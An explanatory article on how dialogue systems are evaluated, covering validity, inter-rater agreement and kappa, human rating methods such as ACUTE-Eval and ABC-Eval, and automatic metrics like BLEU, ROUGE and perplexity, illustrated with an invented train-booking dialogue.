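# Evaluating dialogue systems: how conversational quality is measured and where the measures fall short

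## What would a valid measure of a conversation have to do?

A dialogue system, also called a chatbot or conversational agent, is a program that converses with a person in text or speech over several turns. A turn is one party's contribution before the other takes over. Most histories count Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA as the first dialogue system. It answered typed messages in the 1960s using a small set of rules and keywords. Telephone services for information such as train timetables came later, and in the 2020s developers have increasingly built dialogue systems on large language models.

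Researchers usually divide dialogue systems into task-oriented systems, which help the user reach a checkable goal such as a booking, and open-domain systems, which talk about any subject without such a goal. The difference matters for evaluation because the same number can be a good result for one kind and a bad result for the other. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) note in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* that an ideal task-oriented dialogue satisfies the user in as few interactions as possible, while the builders of social chatbots generally want long conversations. A general assistant may do both in one conversation, so the number of turns is of little use for evaluating it unless evaluators know what the user wanted.

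An invented train-booking dialogue shows why scoring is hard. A user says, "A train to Austin on Friday, please." The system replies, "There is a train to Boston at 9:10 on Friday. Shall I book it?" The user says, "No, Austin." The system answers, "Sorry, Austin. There is one at 9:40. Shall I book it?" The user says, "Yes," and the system says, "Booked."

Many replies to the first request would have been fine. The system could have offered the 9:40 to Austin, listed every Friday train, or asked whether the user preferred the morning. Suppose an evaluator writes one good reply in advance, "There is a train to Austin at 9:40 on Friday", and scores the system by how many of those words its reply contains. The mistaken Boston offer matches eight of the ten words, while the sensible question "Morning or afternoon?" matches none.

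The quality of a conversation also depends on how its turns fit together. "Sorry, Austin" is a good line only because of what came before it. In *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that answers each question correctly but still fails overall because its responses are confusing or inconsistent. They conclude that evaluators have to judge the whole dialogue as well as each exchange.

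The third difficulty is that conversation is a "joint activity", as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call it in *Conversation and its Structure*, so what the user says next depends on what the system just said. For example, a user says "No, Austin" only because the system said Boston. If a better system had said Austin, the user would have answered "Yes". An evaluator who replays the recorded user lines to the better system is therefore testing it on a conversation it would never have had.

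### One name, many measures

Researchers must first decide which quality of a conversation they want to measure, such as coherence or user satisfaction. This quality is called the construct. Constructs cannot be observed directly, so researchers operationalise them, which means defining them in a way that allows measurement, and then choose a measure. For example, they might operationalise user satisfaction as whether the system met the user's expectations, and measure it with a six-question survey.

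In the systematic review *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2026), Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues checked how carefully researchers do this for task-oriented systems. They searched four databases in December 2021, found 3,800 records and kept 122 papers, which used 109 distinct constructs. Of these constructs, 37 concerned the user's experience and 31 the text that the system produces. Only two concerned whether the system understands the user, which is the step that goes wrong in the train dialogue.

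Researchers define and measure correctness, one of the two most common constructs, in many different ways. The 2023 preprint by Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues lists thirteen approaches to measuring it, including classification accuracy, simulated users, manual reading of conversation logs, surveys, and BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation. Some researchers used the term to mean that the information was factually true. One team asked users how "relevant/correct" the answer was, which combines two constructs in one question. Researchers who measured correctness with a survey always used a single item.

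Papers also use the same metric or term for different constructs. They have used BLEU to measure more than five, although the calculation is the same each time. "Understanding" could mean that the system understood the user or that the user understood the system, and other papers called the first of these "interpretation" or "comprehension". "Quality" is probably the worst case, since one team used it for the quality of the information, which is close to correctness, and another for a combination of fluency, consistency and lack of repetition. Few papers defined their constructs, so two that both report an improvement in quality may have measured entirely different things.

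The main sample in Braggaar and colleagues' review ends in 2021, and they screened out most work on spoken and open-domain systems. But newer work also has problems with definitions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks for language models, nearly all of them recent. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, a higher share than among the dialogue papers. Of those definitions, 47.8% were for contested terms, which have many possible definitions or no clear one.

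### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence for it. Face validity means only that the test looks reasonable. Content validity means that the test covers all the important parts of the construct. A "helpfulness" score that counted bookings and ignored wrong information would lack it. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles real use.

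The remaining kinds of validity need data. Convergent validity means that two measures of the same construct give similar results, and discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs give less similar ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Safety benchmarks in the same group often correlated only weakly. Benchmarks for a capability such as reasoning often agreed with benchmarks for other capabilities as strongly as with each other. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

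That is good evidence against trusting a label, but weaker evidence about conversation, because Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark with more than one turn. They also point out that two teams may define "reasoning" differently and both measure their own version well, which could explain a low correlation.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score correlates with an outcome that people care about for its own sake. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) tested this on a commercial matchmaking platform, where the outcome was conversion, the commercial result the platform wanted. The researchers rated dialogues on several dimensions of quality and averaged the ratings with equal weights. The average had a correlation of 0.272 with conversion, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best single dimensions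 did better than the average because the average included dimensions unrelated to conversion. Weights that took conversion into account raised the correlation to 0.351.

In the first phase of that work, higher quality scores had gone with worse outcomes. The researchers attributed much of this to a confound between human and AI conversations, not to a failure of the scoring itself, which shows how easily such a check can mislead. Conversion is also a debatable measure of quality, since a pushy agent might convert more users without holding better conversations. Still, 0.272 is too low to assume that an average of sensible-looking ratings will predict what happens next.

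Few developers run a check this demanding. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered some evidence of validity, even counting fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the tasks resemble real work.

### Reliability and kappa

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement, or a second rater, gives the same score. A fixed formula such as BLEU is reliable because the same text always produces the same number. Human raters are less consistent. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) notes that human evaluation, "often considered the gold standard", is highly sensitive to task design and instructions, and raters disagree even with the same instructions.

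Two raters will sometimes give the same label by luck, so counting how often their labels match is a flawed way to measure agreement. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two coders label 100 utterances from a dialogue as either statements or requests for information.

| | Coder A: statement | Coder A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
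| Coder B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Coder B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The coders agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so observed agreement is 0.70. Now suppose that each coder had handed out labels at random, in the same proportions as before. Both would say "statement" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and both would say "request" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Chance agreement is therefore 0.54. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders actually reached:

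kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. So 70% agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If both coders label 95% of utterances as statements, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa slightly below zero. Raw agreement is misleading for the same reason when raters mark rare events, such as the turn where a conversation breaks down, because two raters who mark almost nothing will agree on almost everything.

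When Braggaar and colleagues screened papers for their review, two people decided separately whether to include each of 64 papers and disagreed on 13. They agreed on 80% of the papers, but kappa was 0.491, which implies that chance would have produced about 60% agreement. Braggaar and colleagues called this level of agreement moderate, discussed the 13 cases and clarified their rules.

Computational linguists have often used 0.67 as the threshold for acceptable agreement, but they have long disagreed about it, partly because the coefficient depends on the model of chance. If chance means that every label is equally likely, the same table gives 0.40 instead of 0.35. Plain kappa also treats all disagreements alike, which suits labels like "statement" but not a five-point scale, where 4 against 5 is a much smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Artstein and Poesio argue that coefficients that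 weight disagreements by size may suit many such tasks better, though they concede that the resulting values are even harder to interpret.

High agreement between raters doesn't show that a measure is valid. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, two raters who prefer long replies could reach a kappa of 0.9 on "coherence" while actually rating length. Low agreement is more informative because it means at least one rater is wrong or the labels don't fit the material.

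### Human judgement as the yardstick

In practice, researchers who propose an automatic score usually defend it by its correlation with human judgement. They collect human ratings for a set of replies or dialogues, compute the score for the same set, and check whether the two rise and fall together. Deriu and colleagues built this into their definition of a good evaluation method, which is a fair record of what the field was hoping for around 2020. They set five requirements:

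- The method should be automatic, at least in part, because human labour is slow and expensive.
- It should be repeatable, with the same result for the same system under the same circumstances.
- Its ratings should correlate with human judgements.
- It should differentiate between dialogue strategies. If developers let users interrupt the system, for example, the effect should show up in the evaluation.
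- It should be explainable, so that developers can see which features of the system affect quality and how.

They wrote that no procedure yet met all the requirements. The methods that tracked human judgement at all needed either human involvement or a lot of engineering. In 2025, Guan and colleagues repeated the core requirements for language-model agents, asking for evaluation methods that are automated, reproducible and aligned with human judgements.

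The first requirement concerns cost and the second reliability. The third, correlation with human ratings, stands in for validity but is a weaker substitute than it looks. When human ratings are noisy, even a perfect measure will correlate poorly with them. When raters answer a vague question about "quality", a high correlation shows that the score tracks whatever they had in mind. And raters can't tell from the word "Booked" in the train dialogue whether the system reserved the right train, so someone has to check the booking.

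### Smoothness and recovery

Two qualities of a conversation are especially easy to lose inside an overall score. Smoothness is how little delay, mistimed overlap and extra effort an exchange costs its participants. Recovery is a conversation's return to a correct shared understanding after an error or misunderstanding. (Conversation analysts have a whole theory of how people do this, under the name of repair.)

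Course slides from ESSLLI, a European summer school on logic, language and information, describe a trade-off between maximising mutual understanding and minimising the effort needed to reach it. A system that confirmed every detail would rarely book the wrong train, but it would be tiresome to use. The slides add that speakers do best to correct mistakes early, when doing so takes less time.

The train dialogue succeeds, but it takes six turns where four would have been enough, and the user has to repeat the destination before both parties are talking about Austin. If the user had been in a hurry, heard "9:10 on Friday" and said "Yes" to the first offer, the conversation would have taken four turns, with no correction or apology, but the user would have a ticket to Boston. This version would rank above the original on a count of turns, and it might also do so on a satisfaction survey if the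 user filled it in before looking at the ticket.

Smoothness is also hard to measure because a transcript leaves most of it out. It doesn't show whether the system said "Sorry, Austin" at once or after four seconds of silence, and a spoken system that paused that long would feel much worse to use. Timestamps would only partly help, because they record the actual wait. Braggaar and colleagues cite 1996 work by Thompson and colleagues in which the wait people perceived predicted their satisfaction better than the actual wait did.

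## How do people rate conversations, and do they agree?

Researchers usually check other measures of conversation against human ratings, but they can collect those ratings in many ways. People can rate their own conversations or someone else's. They can score each turn or the whole dialogue, and they can use a scale or pick the better of two systems. Researchers also choose who the raters are and how to word the question. Any of these choices can change which system appears to be better.

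### Who does the rating

The person who had a conversation usually knows best whether it gave them what they wanted. But paying people to talk to every new system is expensive, so researchers often collect conversations once and have other people rate the transcripts. This also lets them compare a new system with an old one without running the old one again. However, according to *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), these raters can at best estimate the user's satisfaction from their own opinions.

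These estimates are often rough. In *Substance over Style* (2025), people rated 155 of their own conversations with coaching chatbots on 19 questions, and three experts then answered the same questions from the transcripts. Agreement between the two groups was only low to moderate.

Users' own ratings have problems too. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), 115 people rated every reply in their own conversations and were satisfied with 84% of the 8,060 replies, which leaves little room for a better system to score higher. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, also point out that repeatedly asking users for ratings is cumbersome and makes the conversation less fluid. Collecting ratings this way to measure fluidity would therefore reduce it.

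Most outside raters are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms. Trained experts are the main alternative. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which experts agreed with each other more than crowdworkers did and distinguished more clearly between the systems. In a specialised field, experts can agree quite well. Two clinically trained raters in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.80 on how soothing emotional-support replies were, although the confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 0.90. But experts are harder to recruit, and like crowdworkers they may not be the system's intended users.

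### ACUTE-Eval and the wording of questions

The simplest way to rate a conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5, usually called a Likert scale. But one rater may give a 3 to a conversation that another would give a 4. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019), annotators' average ratings differed significantly, so the researchers also computed scores adjusted for each annotator.

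Pairwise comparison reduces this problem because the same rater judges both systems. (Public voting sites for chatbots use it too.) Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, developed a version for whole dialogues, which works as follows:

1. Researchers collect conversations between people and each of two chatbots.
2. A crowdworker sees one conversation from each chatbot, side by side, with the human lines in grey so that they distract less.
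3. The worker answers one question, such as which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. They can't declare a tie, and the researchers encourage them to write a short reason.
4. After many such trials, a statistical test shows whether the winner's share differs from 50% by more than chance would explain.

Each worker did only a few comparisons, so that nobody had too much influence on the result. The first comparison was a check that paired a conversation involving a weak chatbot with one between two people. Li and colleagues discarded workers who preferred the chatbot or never gave a reason.

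They also tested 13 wordings of their questions. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of workers gave the most common answer. When they asked workers to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say which was more interesting, agreement rose to 86.7%. I would be wary of the exact numbers.

 About 20 people answered each version, all about the same pair of conversations, so the gap amounts to three or four people.

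Pairwise comparisons using the best wordings ranked seven chatbots and human speakers in largely the same order as earlier scale ratings, and showed more differences between them. On one set of conversations, 8 of the 10 possible pairings differed significantly in the comparisons and 6 in the scale ratings.

Li and colleagues also tried a cheaper variant in which each chatbot talks to itself and people judge the result. This ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order, except for one whose self-chats quickly degenerated. It won 51% of its comparisons with one rival when both had talked to people, but only 25% when both had talked to themselves. Users would never see that failure, so it is a poor reason to mark the chatbot down.

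### Five methods on the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of rating methods. They tested five:

- In pairwise per-turn evaluation, a crowdworker chats and chooses between replies from two models at every turn. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation.
- Pairwise per-dialogue evaluation is ACUTE-Eval.
- The self-chat variant is ACUTE-Eval on conversations that each model has with itself.
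- In single-model per-turn evaluation, the worker chats with one model and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting.
- In single-model per-dialogue evaluation, the same worker scores the model from 1 to 5 at the end.

The main model was BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters from *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020). Smith and colleagues compared it with three close relatives. One had no minimum reply length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one was trained on Reddit posts but not fine-tuned (trained further) on dialogue datasets. In each conversation with a person, each side spoke six times. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which workers chose the main model when asked which one they preferred.

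| Main model against | Pairwise per-turn | Pairwise per-dialogue | Pairwise self-chat | Single-model per-turn | Single-model per-dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74 | 77 | 82 | 55 | 58 |
| Smaller model | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| No fine-tuning | 93 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 71 |

A different method worked best for distinguishing the models in each of the three pairs. Whole-dialogue comparisons best detected the difference in reply length, end-of-conversation scales the difference in model size, and per-turn comparisons the difference in fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues suggest that length is easy to notice when two conversations are side by side, while a nonsensical reply is most obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation. These explanations are guesses from three pairs of models, and Smith and colleagues say that a general rule would need many more.

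They call a method more sensitive if the main model wins more often, because they expected it to be the better one. This expectation is reasonable when the models differ in fine-tuning, but less so when they differ in reply length. Workers who chose the main model over the one with shorter replies often explained their choice with words like "detailed" and "longer", while those who chose the other model used words like "short" and "direct". If longer replies aren't better, then the 82% shows that self-chat comparisons favour length, and the 58% from the scale may be more accurate.

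The win rates also depend on how researchers combine the turns. Suppose a worker prefers model A on four of six turns and model B on two. There are at least three ways to score the conversation:

- The linear score is 4 / (4 + 2), or 67%.
- The squared score is 4² / (4² + 2²) = 16 / 20, or 80%.
- Under winner-takes-all, A gets 100% because it won more turns.

The 93% in the table is a winner-takes-all figure that leaves out the first turn. With linear scoring over all six turns, the same data give 80%, which is still the highest figure in its row but by a much smaller margin. Winner-takes-all scoring also made the results less stable. When Smith and colleagues split the size comparison into 45-minute blocks of work, the standard deviation of the win rate was 8 percentage points with linear scoring and 24 with winner-takes-all.

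The first turn mostly consists of greetings, which was a reason to drop it. Raters preferred the main model to the smaller one in only 26% of first turns, perhaps because the main model opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often. They preferred it in 56% of second turns.

People don't weight all turns equally when they score a whole dialogue. Smith and colleagues used regression to predict workers' final scores from their marks for each turn, and later turns generally had more influence. This suggests a recency effect, in which people give more weight to what they saw last. A system that starts badly and ends well may therefore score higher than one that does the reverse.

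Both kinds of single-model rating also varied a lot with the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were available. Smith and colleagues dealt with this by testing all four models at the same time. If one system averaged 4.2 one week and another averaged 4.0 the next, those scores wouldn't show which was better.

Mixing one part per-turn comparisons with five parts self-chat comparisons helped somewhat. The mix gave 80%, 54% and 69% on the three pairs, which was a reasonable compromise but well below the 93% that per-turn comparisons reached alone.

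### Marking behaviours with ABC-Eval

Another approach is to ask annotators what the chatbot did rather than how good it was. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced ABC-Eval, in which annotators read each chatbot turn and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the chatbot contradicted something it said earlier, ignored the user or got a fact wrong. ABC-Eval covers 16 such behaviours, and a chatbot's score on each is the share of its turns that show it.

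The annotators needed a lot of preparation. In an early pilot, they tracked between four and nine behaviours at once and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.18. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement. Finch and colleagues split the work into eight smaller tasks, and alpha rose to 0.49. Some of the gain came from using more graduate annotators, but alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50 among graduates alone. The researchers also added training conversations with correct answers provided, and let annotators continue only if they made few mistakes on the last one.

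In the main study, students held 400 conversations with four chatbots. Annotators from a specialist company evaluated the conversations with ABC-Eval, per-turn scales, whole-dialogue scales and comparisons, and a second annotator repeated the evaluation for 100 of them. The annotators agreed more on most of the ABC-Eval behaviours than on most of the scales and comparisons.

Finch and colleagues then tested predictive validity, or how well the annotators' labels predicted the quality ratings given by the students who had held the conversations. ABC-Eval labels for emotional understanding, relevance and consistency generally predicted these ratings better than the equivalent scales did, and comparisons predicted them worst. Common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors, while displays of knowledge predicted little. Predictive validity is better evidence than agreement alone because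 it connects outside annotators' labels to the participants' own opinions.

The labels were also good at telling chatbots apart. Among four chatbots, the rate of self-contradiction differed significantly in five of the six possible pairs. Consistency scales detected two differences, whether annotators rated turns or whole dialogues, and comparisons detected one. Across all eight qualities that the older methods covered, per-turn scales detected 26 of 48 possible differences, whole-dialogue scales 18 and comparisons 6.

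That last result conflicts with ACUTE-Eval, where comparisons were more sensitive than scales. Differences between the studies might explain the conflict. Finch and colleagues allowed annotators to answer "neither", used conversations of about 30 turns, and limited every method to the same small number of conversations or pairs. Li and colleagues made annotators choose one side, used shorter conversations, and took their scale ratings from earlier papers. It isn't clear which difference matters most, so neither result justifies a general preference for comparisons or scales.

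Annotating a dialogue with ABC-Eval's final set of labels took a median of 15.2 minutes, longer than comparisons (4.4) or whole-dialogue scales (2.8) but shorter than per-turn scales (19.9). Finch and colleagues recommend the whole-dialogue scale for overall quality and suggest adding behaviour labels to find specific weaknesses. They had hoped to use students and ordinary crowdworkers, but few students took part and few crowdworkers passed the training, so the results may not hold for cheaper raters.

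### How much one rating is worth

Human judgement is a gold standard in the strict sense only if one careful person's score is close to the right answer. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* with 124 crowdworkers and 200 conversations about films to watch. About five workers rated each conversation on 18 qualities while imagining that they were the person looking for a film.

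Ratings vary because some conversations are better than others, because some raters are stricter than others, and for all the other reasons that make up the residual. Müller and colleagues estimated how much variance came from each:

reliability of one rating = conversation variance / (conversation variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Differences between the conversations explained only 30% of the variance in workers' individual ratings of satisfaction and accuracy, and only 12% for humanness.

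Averaging scores from several raters improves reliability because it divides the rater and residual variance by the number of raters. With about five raters, reliability rose to 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.41 for humanness. Müller and colleagues follow a convention that counts reliability above 0.75 as good. By the same formula, reaching 0.75 would take seven raters for satisfaction and 22 for humanness.

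The workers also had trouble telling the qualities apart. Their ratings of satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system rose and fell together, and so did their ratings of accuracy, usefulness and ease of use. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every answer. So 18 scores may provide only a few independent pieces of information. Both speakers in these conversations were people, however, so ratings of chatbots might follow a different pattern.

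Agreement between raters varies widely across studies. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 generated responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a reliability of about 0.27 for the average rating of five readers judging stories by leading models. An earlier study using the same questions found a reliability of 0.60, but its stories differed more in quality.

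Under the formula, reliability falls when the items are nearly equal in quality, even if the raters are just as careful as before, because there is little real variance to detect. This is a problem for anyone comparing the best current chatbots, since they need to measure small differences.

### Noise and taste

Two annotators may disagree because one was careless or because they want different things. *GrowLoop* (2026) gives the example of a user who is about to be late on their third day at work because of subway maintenance. One annotator thought the user just needed reassurance that this was an acceptable excuse. Another found the chatbot's advice logical and thorough. Both views are reasonable, and more training wouldn't change either annotator's mind.

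Asking the same person again is the best way to separate noise in ratings from differences in taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions and repeated 75 of the choices three days later. They chose the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

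Disagreement between raters limits how well any automatic judge could do. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are no ties and each rater independently picks the more popular option 80% of the time. Two raters would then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a judge that always picked the more popular option would still disagree with a rater 20% of the time.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for similar inconsistencies in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference. Another 32% were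 preferences that people seemed to construct on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, and classifying those cases required judgement. Repeated ratings also cannot detect every problem. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both will be consistent but will measure different constructs.

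*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. After chatting with a language model, participants answered yes-or-no questions about each turn twice, once for what the model did and once for what they would have preferred. Their answers can show whether people disagree about the behaviour or only about whether they like it.

Averaging ratings works well for reducing noise, but it can hide real differences in what users want. If half the users want reassurance and half want advice, an average of 3 out of 5 describes neither group, and reporting the two groups separately would be more useful. Human judgement is still the best available evidence of what users like, but a single rating is too unreliable to serve as a gold standard, and on matters of taste there may be no single correct score.

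### Crowdworkers who use AI

Some of these ratings may come from language models rather than people. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The true share of affected studies could be higher, since detection is unreliable and the most experienced researchers reported the problem more often. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on one platform admitted using them for open-ended questions.

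The survey covered written answers, so it doesn't show how often workers let a model choose their ratings. But many dialogue evaluations also require workers to write. In Smith and colleagues' per-turn methods, the worker types the user's side of the conversation, so a worker who pasted in a model's messages would change the conversation being rated. Li and colleagues' rule of discarding workers who never give a reason is also much weaker now, because a language model can supply a plausible reason in seconds.

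Researchers who had noticed participants using AI most often cited an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Common precautions included warnings and attention checks, and some researchers disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues consider the existing efforts insufficient. Nine of their respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

### Rating the train dialogue

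In the train dialogue, the system offers Boston, corrects itself to Austin and then says "Booked". The mistake might lower a whole-dialogue score a little, but a 4 out of 5 wouldn't show where the problem was or whether there was one. The recency effect would probably help the system, since its last two turns are fine. Raters comparing it with a dialogue that went straight to Austin would probably prefer the direct one, but their choice wouldn't show why unless they explained it.

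Per-turn ratings would locate the error. If a worker marked the Boston offer as bad and the other two turns as good, the system would score 67%, but a winner-takes-all rule would raise that to 100%. An ABC-Eval annotator could also identify the type of error, because one of the 16 labels is for turns that contradict or misremember what the user said. The system would get that label on one of its three turns.

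If the hurried user accepts the train to Boston, an outside reader may be a better judge than the user, because the transcript shows that the user asked for Austin.

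## Can a formula or a trained scorer replace the raters?

Developers change their systems far more often than they can pay people to rate them. From the mid-2010s to about 2023, researchers therefore proposed dozens of automatic scores. Some are fixed formulas that compare a reply with one written in advance, and others are neural networks trained to tell good replies from bad ones. Most are now rarely used, because developers who want an automatic score usually prompt a large language model for it. But the tests that the older scores failed apply just as well to newer ones.

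### BLEU and ROUGE on the train dialogue

BLEU and ROUGE, a similar score from automatic summarisation, count the words that a reply shares with a reference, which is a good reply that someone wrote beforehand. Suppose the user asks for a train to Austin on Friday and the reference is "There is a train to Austin at 9:40 on Friday. Shall I book it?" One system gets the city wrong and says, "There is a train to Boston at 9:10 on Friday. Shall I book it?" Another asks, "Sure, what time on Friday suits you?" The first reply scores higher because it shares most of its words with the reference, while the second, which is a reasonable reply, shares only "on Friday".

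Ignoring punctuation, BLEU works as follows:

1. Count how many of the reply's words also occur in the reference. The Boston reply matches 12 of 14 words (0.86). The question matches only "on" and "Friday", which is 2 of 7 (0.29).
2. Do the same for pairs of neighbouring words. The Boston reply matches 9 of 13 pairs (0.69) and the question 1 of 6 (0.17).
3. Take the geometric mean of the two shares, which is 0.77 for the Boston reply and 0.22 for the question.
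4. Multiply by a penalty if the reply is shorter than the reference. The penalty is exp(1 − reference length / reply length). The question is half as long as the reference, so its penalty is exp(−1), or 0.37, and its score falls to 0.08. The Boston reply keeps its 0.77.

This version is BLEU-2. The more common BLEU-4 also counts sequences of three and four words, which gives the Boston reply 0.63 and the question 0. (In practice, most software adds a tiny constant to avoid exact zeros.)

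ROUGE-L, the usual version for dialogue, is based on the longest series of words that appears in both the reply and the reference in the same order, with gaps allowed. That series has 12 words for the Boston reply and 2 for the question. The score averages the share of the reply and the share of the reference that the series covers, again using a mean weighted toward the lower value. The Boston reply scores 0.86 and the question scores 0.19.

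So every version gives a much higher score to the reply that would send the user to the wrong city. Word overlap works better for translation because a sentence has relatively few good translations. Adding references would raise the question's score but would not lower the Boston offer's.

Word overlap is also easy to game. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) examines F-1, a simple overlap score that the creators of the Topical-Chat dialogue dataset had used. A program that always outputs the dataset's ten most common tokens, a meaningless string of words like "the" and "that" plus a full stop, scored 25.6, which was 3.6 points higher than the creators' own trained model.

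### What people thought of the same replies

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested whether such scores agree with human judgement on casual Twitter conversations and technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 conversations from each source and collected five possible next replies for each conversation: a random line from elsewhere in the data, one reply from each of three models, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate the replies were, from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded two volunteers who agreed too little with the others. The median kappa between raters was about 0.55.

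The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. Spearman's coefficient compares only the order of the items, while Pearson's measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR (overlap that allows synonyms) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
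| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic scores had a statistically significant correlation with the human ratings on Ubuntu. This should have been an easy test, since a random line and a human reply usually differ a lot in quality, and the two halves of the raters agreed readily.

Even the 0.36 on Twitter depended in good part on words that carry little meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words, BLEU-2's correlation fell to 0.20. With only 100 replies per source, the figures are also imprecise. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) reported correlations of just 0.04 for BLEU-2 and 0.05 for BLEU-4 on 4,104 rated Twitter replies. Each reply had a single rating, and that noise would lower any correlation, but it can't explain the whole drop, because a trained scorer reached 0.43 on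 part of the same data.

The average of word vectors is a bad score that can seem to work. Each word gets a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text, and the score compares the average list for the reply with the average for the reference. On both Twitter and Ubuntu, a neural retrieval model scored significantly higher than two simpler ones. But on Ubuntu the score had no relationship with quality as people judged it, so a researcher who saw only the comparison between models could wrongly conclude that it was detecting quality.

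### Perplexity and the Meena study

Perplexity doesn't score a reply at all. It measures how well a model predicts what people actually said in conversations that were not part of its training. The model reads the conversation so far and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The evaluator looks up the probability of the token that the person really used, and repeats this for the whole text:

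perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the correct tokens)

If the model gave one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A model that chose among four equally likely tokens each time would have the same perplexity. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

In 2020, perplexity seemed to be the automatic measure researchers were looking for. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained many versions of Meena, a Google chatbot, that differed in size, architecture and training time. Crowdworkers then judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would suit many other remarks.

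The second question, whether a reply is specific, turned out to be necessary. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. But none of the trivial program's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were.

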